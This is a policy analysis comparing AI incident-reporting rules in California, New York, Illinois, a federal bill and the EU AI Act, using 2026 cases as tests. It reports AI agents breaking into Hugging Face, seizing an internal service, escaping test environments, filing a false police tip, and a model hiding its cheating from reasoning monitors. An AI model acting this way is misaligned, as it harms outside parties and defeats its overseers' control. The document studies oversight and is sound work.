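New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Gluck (2026) found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the agreed changes brought the act closer to California's law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the amended version to March 2026. The governor of Illinois then signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Dunne (2026). Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force during the break-ins.

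| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (safety frameworks and audits from 2028) |
| Definition of a critical safety incident | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Same | Same |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
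| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes, and stronger than California's |

New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public-records law. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would make reports more useful for containing an incident, but it would not affect events that the definition leaves out. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument against reporting in all three states.

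The Illinois audits are a bigger change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that from 2028 an independent auditor must check each large developer's compliance every year. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the audit reports. An auditor could find an incident that the company should have reported, or that the company never looked for incidents. California's legislature also considered requiring audits but dropped the proposal.

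Many lawyers and lobbyists now treat the shared text as a de facto national standard. KPMG (2026) raises this possibility but warns that federal action could displace some state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the common framework under the name "reverse federalism". Uniform state laws save developers work, but they also make the definition harder to improve, because the first state to widen it ends the uniformity.

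### When does reporting pay?

Suppose an incident clearly qualifies, and a company is deciding whether to obey. Reporting costs it an amount r, made up of bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits. If it conceals the incident, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway. The company then pays r after all, plus an extra amount f for having hidden it. The expected cost of concealment is q(r + f), so reporting is cheaper when

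q > r ÷ (r + f).

The figures below are illustrative and assume that r is $20 million.

| Extra cost of a failed concealment (f) | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53's maximum fine) | 95% |
| $3 million (maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois) | 87% |
| $10 million (maximum fine in an earlier version of SB 53) | 67% |
| $600 million (fine plus a heavy loss of trust and business) | 3% |

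If the fine were the only penalty for not reporting, a company that cared only about money would report an incident only if it was almost certain to be caught. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million face no fine, so their threshold probability of being caught is 100%. Doubt about whether an incident meets the definition also lowers the expected fine. If the attorney general had only an even chance of persuading a court that the incident qualified, the expected fine would be $500,000 and the threshold nearly 98%.

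Whistleblowers raise q. If each person who knows about an incident has an independent 1% chance of speaking up, the chance of exposure is about 40% with 50 such people and reaches 95% with about 300. Legal protection raises each person's chance of speaking up, but SB 53 protects only part of the workforce, and a late amendment removed contractors. Victims also raise q. Hugging Face went public first, so OpenAI had very little chance of keeping the attack secret for long. By contrast, the Philadelphia police had filed Claude's false murder tip as spam, but Anthropic reported it anyway.

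Reputation matters mostly through its effect on f. A company that sells itself as trustworthy, or has promised its customers openness, loses more than the maximum fine if it is caught concealing an incident. A false statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation of SB 53. Reputation may also lower r for a company known for candour, if customers give it credit for reporting incidents.

The formula assumes that reporting an incident makes it public, which SB 53 does not require. Suppose instead that a confidential report costs $200,000 in staff and legal time, and that filing it makes the incident no more likely to reach the public. The company then only has to compare $200,000 with q times f, so with a $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper once q exceeds 20%. Confidentiality could therefore increase compliance more than a tenfold increase in the fine would, as long as companies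 believe that a report will stay confidential and will not lead to a bigger case against them.

They have some reason to doubt it. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53 and may see the reports, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) describes the claim as about missing safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to, and the suit raises r for the next company in its position. The suit may also encourage companies to prevent such attacks, which a reporting duty does only indirectly.

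### How wide should the duty be?

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly argue that a broader bill might not have become law. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 and narrowed it further to overcome opposition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators made late changes that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

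A narrow duty can also be defended on its merits. Trivial reports could overwhelm an emergency office with few AI specialists. Anthropic's scan of its own records, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found nothing as serious as the break-ins the company already knew about. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for keeping the definition of a frontier model aligned across states, so that companies don't face a growing patchwork of rules. A modest first law also gives the state time to learn. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules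 to keep up.

A state learns very little from a law triggered mainly by deaths and huge losses because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, governments would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, until someone has investigated. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but under the fourth definition the developer needs the answers before it knows whether to file one.

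Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards. To limit the burden, they suggest requiring reports of a few lines for many kinds of event and full accounts only for the worst. Less urgent incidents could have later deadlines, and companies could combine and anonymise some reports. An agency with power to make rules could drop a category once it was no longer informative, and one with power to investigate could ask follow-up questions.

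This seems the stronger side of the argument, given the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the act as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before policymakers commit to stricter rules. The most informative incidents of 2026 were near misses by the act's standards, and the state learned about them from company announcements and the press. A wider duty would still need some filter for severity, or the state would have to sort through the 9.2 million transcripts itself.

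### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

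The monitoring duty would matter most, because SB 53's deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident. However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was quite narrow. It covered conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack, and it would not require anyone to be hurt. It would probably not include Claude's false police tip or its visa applications, because the model used forms open to anyone. It also would not include the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, because no third party was involved.

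Some observers suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for seeking regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, on how such rules could become a "moat" that protects established developers from newcomers. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. It also said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if its rivals faced the same burden. Kimura still accepted that the rules might be necessary. They would also give established developers less protection from newcomers if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in revenue.

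The request does not appear to have changed the law so far. When Mission Local later asked about SB 53's limits, the governor's office replied that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but it announced no update. On November 10, Ziosi's list of things California would need to do still included getting enough information about serious incidents to the government. The act provides for a yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

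## The FRONTIER Act and the federal reporting process: wider triggers and near misses

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report that attack, because it covers a loss of control even when nobody is injured. Congress had not passed it by early December.

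### Three tiers of developer, four kinds of incident

The bill sorts developers into tiers, first by the computing power used to train their models and then by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a transparency report with each new model |
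| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety at least every six months |

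Even a company with no revenue must report incidents once it starts training a large enough model, and it faces the same maximum fine as the biggest developers. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill keeps the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53, but developers would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It also keeps SB 53's narrow wording on models that deceive their developers, which already covered incidents that caused no harm. A catastrophic risk that materialises is the only kind of incident that must still cause harm to be reportable.

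A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred, so the developer could not wait to finish an investigation. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The difference would have mattered in July. On July 5, OpenAI staff found that the agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have disputed that the takeover qualified, perhaps by arguing that a company keeps control of any model it can still shut down.

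The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If a court treated every late day as a violation, 30 days of concealment could cost $30 million. In the earlier example, where an incident costs a company $20 million once it becomes public, reporting would then be cheaper than concealment if the chance of exposure were above 40%, compared with 95% under SB 53.

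### What the government could do with a report

The FRONTIER Act requires about as little information in a report as California does, although the official in charge may require more by regulation. A report on the events of July 5 could have met these requirements without mentioning that OpenAI planned to restart the tests two days later.

The bill gives the office that receives reports no general power to investigate them. The office cannot compel witnesses to testify or demand a company's logs. It can, however, order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The licensed assessor would have a right to see unredacted records and systems and to question staff, and the government could ask for the assessor's full report and supporting material. But the developer hires the assessor, and the office cannot order smaller frontier developers to undergo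 this assessment.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one the company uses only internally. This power goes beyond disclosure because it would let the Secretary act directly on the information received. But few incidents would meet that standard, and the bill does not require anyone to pass ordinary incident reports from the office to the Secretary.

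*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the position of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only through a definition. An earlier discussion draft authorised $100 million a year and allowed technical experts to be paid above the usual government scale. The July text omits both provisions and lets the office charge large developers only for the cost of running their registry. The 72-hour reporting deadline will achieve little if nobody with technical knowledge reads the reports.

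The public would learn even less. The office would send Congress and the president anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports, and those who did could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. The bill exempts safety assessments, but not incident reports, from the federal freedom of information law, although a company could still claim that law's existing protection for trade secrets.

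### The override of state laws

The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors expected the bill to override the California, New York and Illinois laws.

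The override of state laws protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal reporting duty that would replace those laws applies only above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require incident reports from a smaller developer, even though that developer would not have to report to the federal government either.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the override has no end date. The July text also would not stop a company from firing an employee who reports through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public. The text does not tie the override to the federal duties, so if a court found those duties unconstitutional, states might still be unable to replace them with their own.

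### November's revisions and the competing bills

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

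On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions that would leave stronger state laws in place and extend reporting to near misses, deception of developers and incidents a company should have known about. The July text already covers deception, but only where it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is very hard to judge within three days.

The "should have known" standard may be the most important of these changes, because a company could no longer avoid the duty by failing to look. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in from January, and 72 days to notice that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the police. Under this standard, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful developer would have found such events sooner. Companies would need to know how much monitoring counts as reasonable, and it would be better for an agency to define that in advance than for a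 court to decide it afterwards.

Three other members of the House published an outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments and had not released the bill's text.

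Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a narrower bill in June. It would set a seven-day reporting deadline and have the Commerce Department decide which models to cover, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, which the FRONTIER Act does not require.

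### The executive branch's requests

Federal agencies were working on AI incidents before the break-ins became public. In May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, held a workshop on the subject. NIST's slides from the event, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while a report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented a third task, adding AI to existing government and industry emergency response plans.

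In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents and ordered a process for disclosing them. NIST has also worked with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, to set out voluntary practices. These define both a "control incident" and a "control near miss", so they cover close calls that SB 53 does not.

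None of these federal measures yet binds developers as a disclosure mandate would. The White House named no penalty, and an agency cannot fine a company without authority from Congress. Companies that want government contracts or fear stricter rules may still comply with the demand. SB 53 is currently the only law or proposal discussed so far that can penalise a large US developer for failing to report a critical safety incident.

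### Why close calls are informative

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what altitude their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn TWA's.

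A near miss shares most of its causes with an accident, shows which safeguard worked, and leaves witnesses and records intact. People may be more willing to talk about it because nobody was hurt. The July 5 takeover inside OpenAI was such a warning, and Hugging Face was in as poor a position to learn about it as TWA had been.

Near misses are also more common than accidents, which makes it possible to measure whether a safety reform works. Suppose AI agents across the industry escape from their test environments 50 times a year, and one escape in 100 causes serious harm. That is one serious accident every two years on average. If a new safeguard halves the number of escapes, the yearly count falls from 50 to 25, a drop of nearly three standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. Serious accidents fall to one every four years, and someone counting only those would need a hundred years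 of data from before the change and another hundred from after it to have equally strong evidence.

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that companies find and report every escape. The count could also fall because they had stopped looking. Near misses can also differ in kind from the worst accidents, so a company could eliminate many harmless escapes without reducing the risk from a model that hides its behaviour well.

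### How NASA persuaded pilots to report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, after the TWA crash, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

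1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a safety problem. The form has a detachable strip with the person's name and contact details.
2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the person with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it and removes identifying details from the report before adding it to a database. It sends out a warning if the hazard looks urgent.
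4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the strip as proof of having reported. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The immunity is limited. The violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must normally have filed a report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes. It also applies only to the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't prevent a lawsuit by someone who was hurt.

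The FAA gave up little in this bargain, because it would otherwise never have heard about most of these mistakes. The bargain would need adapting for AI, because NASA's system protects individuals, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require reports from companies. A company runs thousands of agents and would use up a once-in-five-years allowance almost immediately. A closer equivalent would protect the engineer who reports a problem, and reduce the company's penalties only for inadvertent incidents that it reports promptly and then fixes.

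### A reporting desk and an investigator

NASA collects many accounts through its system and looks for patterns in them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rather than NASA's system, handles visits to crash sites. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that can compel companies to hand over evidence and chooses its own questions, but it cannot regulate or fine anybody. It determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, and courts may not admit its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work, but the board writes the findings.

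METR's investigation at OpenAI had some of these features, including technical skill and published findings, but METR had to negotiate the terms. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could also have examined the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

The US government has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, found that a 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service was preventable. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and its authority came from an executive order rather than a statute. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. An AI investigator created by executive order would be just as easy to abolish.

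### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The table compares them with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| GovAI's recommendation | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Partly: covers harmless losses of control, but not attempts that a safeguard blocked |
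| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Mostly: incidents count whether or not the company has released the model |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Only if the government orders an assessment of a very large developer |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | No |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | No rule for agents' logs |
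| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | No |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Plans and checks for very large developers; no system for sharing lessons |

The recommendations depend on each other. An investigator can do little if the company has deleted its logs. Unless agents are traceable, a victim may not know which company to contact, as Hugging Face found in July.

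Wei and Heim's study of nine industries offers a way to compare reporting systems rather than a single template. They compare systems by their goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents are covered, how far a risk must develop before it is reported, whether the law enforces reporting, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report. Aviation runs separate systems for learning and accountability. The FRONTIER Act would send all reports to one office and share them with state officials who can sue, which is a poor arrangement for learning about near misses.

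### Objections to a near-miss duty

If companies had to report every anomaly, trivial reports could bury the important ones. Sensible categories would reduce the number of reports. For example, developers could send individual reports only when an agent got past a safeguard or reached an outside system, and send periodic totals for blocked attempts. They would need to include the number of agent runs searched with those totals. NASA's analysts manage a large volume of reports by reading each one briefly and choosing some for full analysis.

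Companies also fear that plaintiffs will use their reports against them, and there is some basis for this, since California sued over an attack that OpenAI itself had disclosed. Congress included a safe harbour in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It bars the use of a company's report as evidence in court but leaves ordinary records, such as logs, open to plaintiffs, so the company can still be held liable for its conduct. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. A safe harbour that also covered those records would go too far, because it would let a company deprive victims of evidence by reporting first.

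A near-miss duty could also give companies a stronger reason not to monitor their models closely, because close monitoring would then uncover more events that they had to report. Trahan's "should have known" standard would counter this, as would a direct duty to monitor like the one OpenAI asked California to adopt. Regulators would also have to avoid ranking companies by how many reports they file. Aviation safety specialists often treat a rise in voluntary reports as a sign of trust rather than of worsening safety.

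The hardest problem, which has no close parallel in aviation, is that a model trained not to attempt escapes may instead learn to attempt them only when it is unlikely to be caught. The number of reports would fall in either case. OpenAI researchers saw a similar effect in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning and it continued to cheat without mentioning it. Companies already want to train away embarrassing behaviour, and a reporting rule could give them more reason to do so.

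Reports would be more useful here if they described how the developer changed the model afterwards, and if outside testers checked the changed model in situations not covered in its training. The government would also learn more by collecting these reports early, while models still misbehave in ways their developers can notice.

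## The EU AI Act: reporting serious incidents

California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did report it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report "serious incidents" under two separate duties, one for powerful general-purpose models and one for AI products used in sensitive areas. So far only the first duty has had much practical effect.

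### Two duties and one definition

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Companies that provide these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the report must also cover possible corrective measures, and the company must inform national authorities where appropriate.

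Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers normally report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), this authority checks AI systems already on sale and can request documents and impose fines.

One event could trigger both duties. If a recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model unlawfully rejected disabled applicants, the tool's maker would report to a national authority, and OpenAI might have to report its model's role to the AI Office.

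Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

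This sets a much lower bar than California's SB 53, but it still excludes near misses and is vague. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define many of these terms and that companies have complained about the confusion.

### Deadlines and follow-up reports

Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets one for each type of harm. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant companies have signed.

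| Type of harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread breach of EU law affecting people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
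| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are upper limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. The maximum period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Under the code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved (ALLAI, 2025).

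The difference would have mattered in July, when Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20, so a five-day deadline would have ended on July 25. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, the code does require signatories to look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report problems. A company that searched its own records whenever another firm announced an attack by an unknown AI agent might have found the connection several days sooner.

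Under the code, a company must send an initial report by the deadline in the table, intermediate reports at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must eventually cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. This is far more than the short description California requires. If OpenAI had filed its first report on July 21 and the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due by August 18, eight days before the company published its technical report.

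Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, but the provider must investigate without delay and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission. Freshfields explains that the organisation using the system must take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

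### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 formally takes effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. But an amendment in July postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article will have little practical effect until then. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* described the delay as part of a deal to scale back the Act.

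Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum therefore exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million.

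A company with turnover of $20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to $600 million. In the earlier example of a $20 million incident, reporting would be cheaper than concealment if the chance of exposure were above about 3%. But the vague definition weakens this incentive, because the company might persuade the Commission or a court that the incident wasn't serious. If that possibility reduced the expected fine to $30 million, the threshold would rise to 40%.

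The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 does not settle what counts as a serious incident for general-purpose models, because it does not cover the reports that providers of these models make to the AI Office (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has published a template for those reports, but the law firm Latham & Watkins found that the code of practice left the reporting criteria open and gave companies some leeway.

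### From OpenAI's notice to a possible investigation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. If so, OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, told The Next Web that Parliament "learned of it from a corporate blog".

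OpenAI did not report every incident. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. It also filed no report about the German-language website that its agents had used as a message board.

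Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. The definition of a serious incident gives some support for that reading, because neither case clearly caused serious harm. But under that reading, the AI Office has to learn about such cases from outsiders, much as California's officials do.

The AI Office's power to request information is a clearer advantage over California's law. It sent its first round of formal requests in August, and Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies as recipients. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests covered topics including security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use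 of their models. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. Under the procedure that can lead to a fine, a company may see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

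The AI Office has few people for this work. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, and five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover break-ins that happen during tests, an argument Huxiu sets out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that puts a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. A company may therefore owe no incident reports about a model it has not released.

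The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for this argument because it involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the research model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Sol's involvement is the simplest basis for a duty to report, and a future attack might involve only unreleased models.

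People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, because it requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release. But a fine on this basis would punish poor risk assessment without settling whether companies must report incidents that happen during tests.

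California's SB 53 covers models still in training but few kinds of incident, while the EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm but may not apply until the company releases the model. A rule that applied during training and used the EU's lower threshold would cover more of what went wrong in 2026, though still not the near misses.

### Harms without a single event

A serious-incident report describes an event with a date, a cause and a victim. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that some widespread harms do not take this form. It calls them "standing conditions", meaning continuing harms that are mild in most cases but affect very many people. Examples include gradual manipulation and psychological harm from talking to chatbots.

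Gomez and colleagues wrote an eight-part procedure for deciding which incidents need international attention and applied it to ten cases. It worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It identified psychological harm from chatbots as serious only when it grouped many minor cases. SB 53 has no rule for grouping cases, and the AI Act mentions harms that spread at scale but gives companies no method for detecting them. By contrast, the EU's digital resilience law for finance requires firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

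Grouping causes a problem of its own, because a harm that never stops would trigger a report all the time. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose tolerance-based monitoring, which they take from finance. Banks expect some fraud and escalate the matter when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different developers are comparable.
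2. Measure each harm continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Set a baseline and limits, and require a report when the rate jumps, keeps rising or crosses a fixed level.

Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. The current definition could require a report if OpenAI linked ChatGPT to a particular death, but it might not require one for any of the other cases.

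Suppose the rules required a report whenever the rate rose 10% above the baseline, and a new version of ChatGPT raised it from 0.07% to 0.08%. About 70,000 more people a week would show these signs, and OpenAI would have to report the change even though no single event had occurred. Chance alone would normally move the weekly count by only about 700, so the rise would need another explanation.

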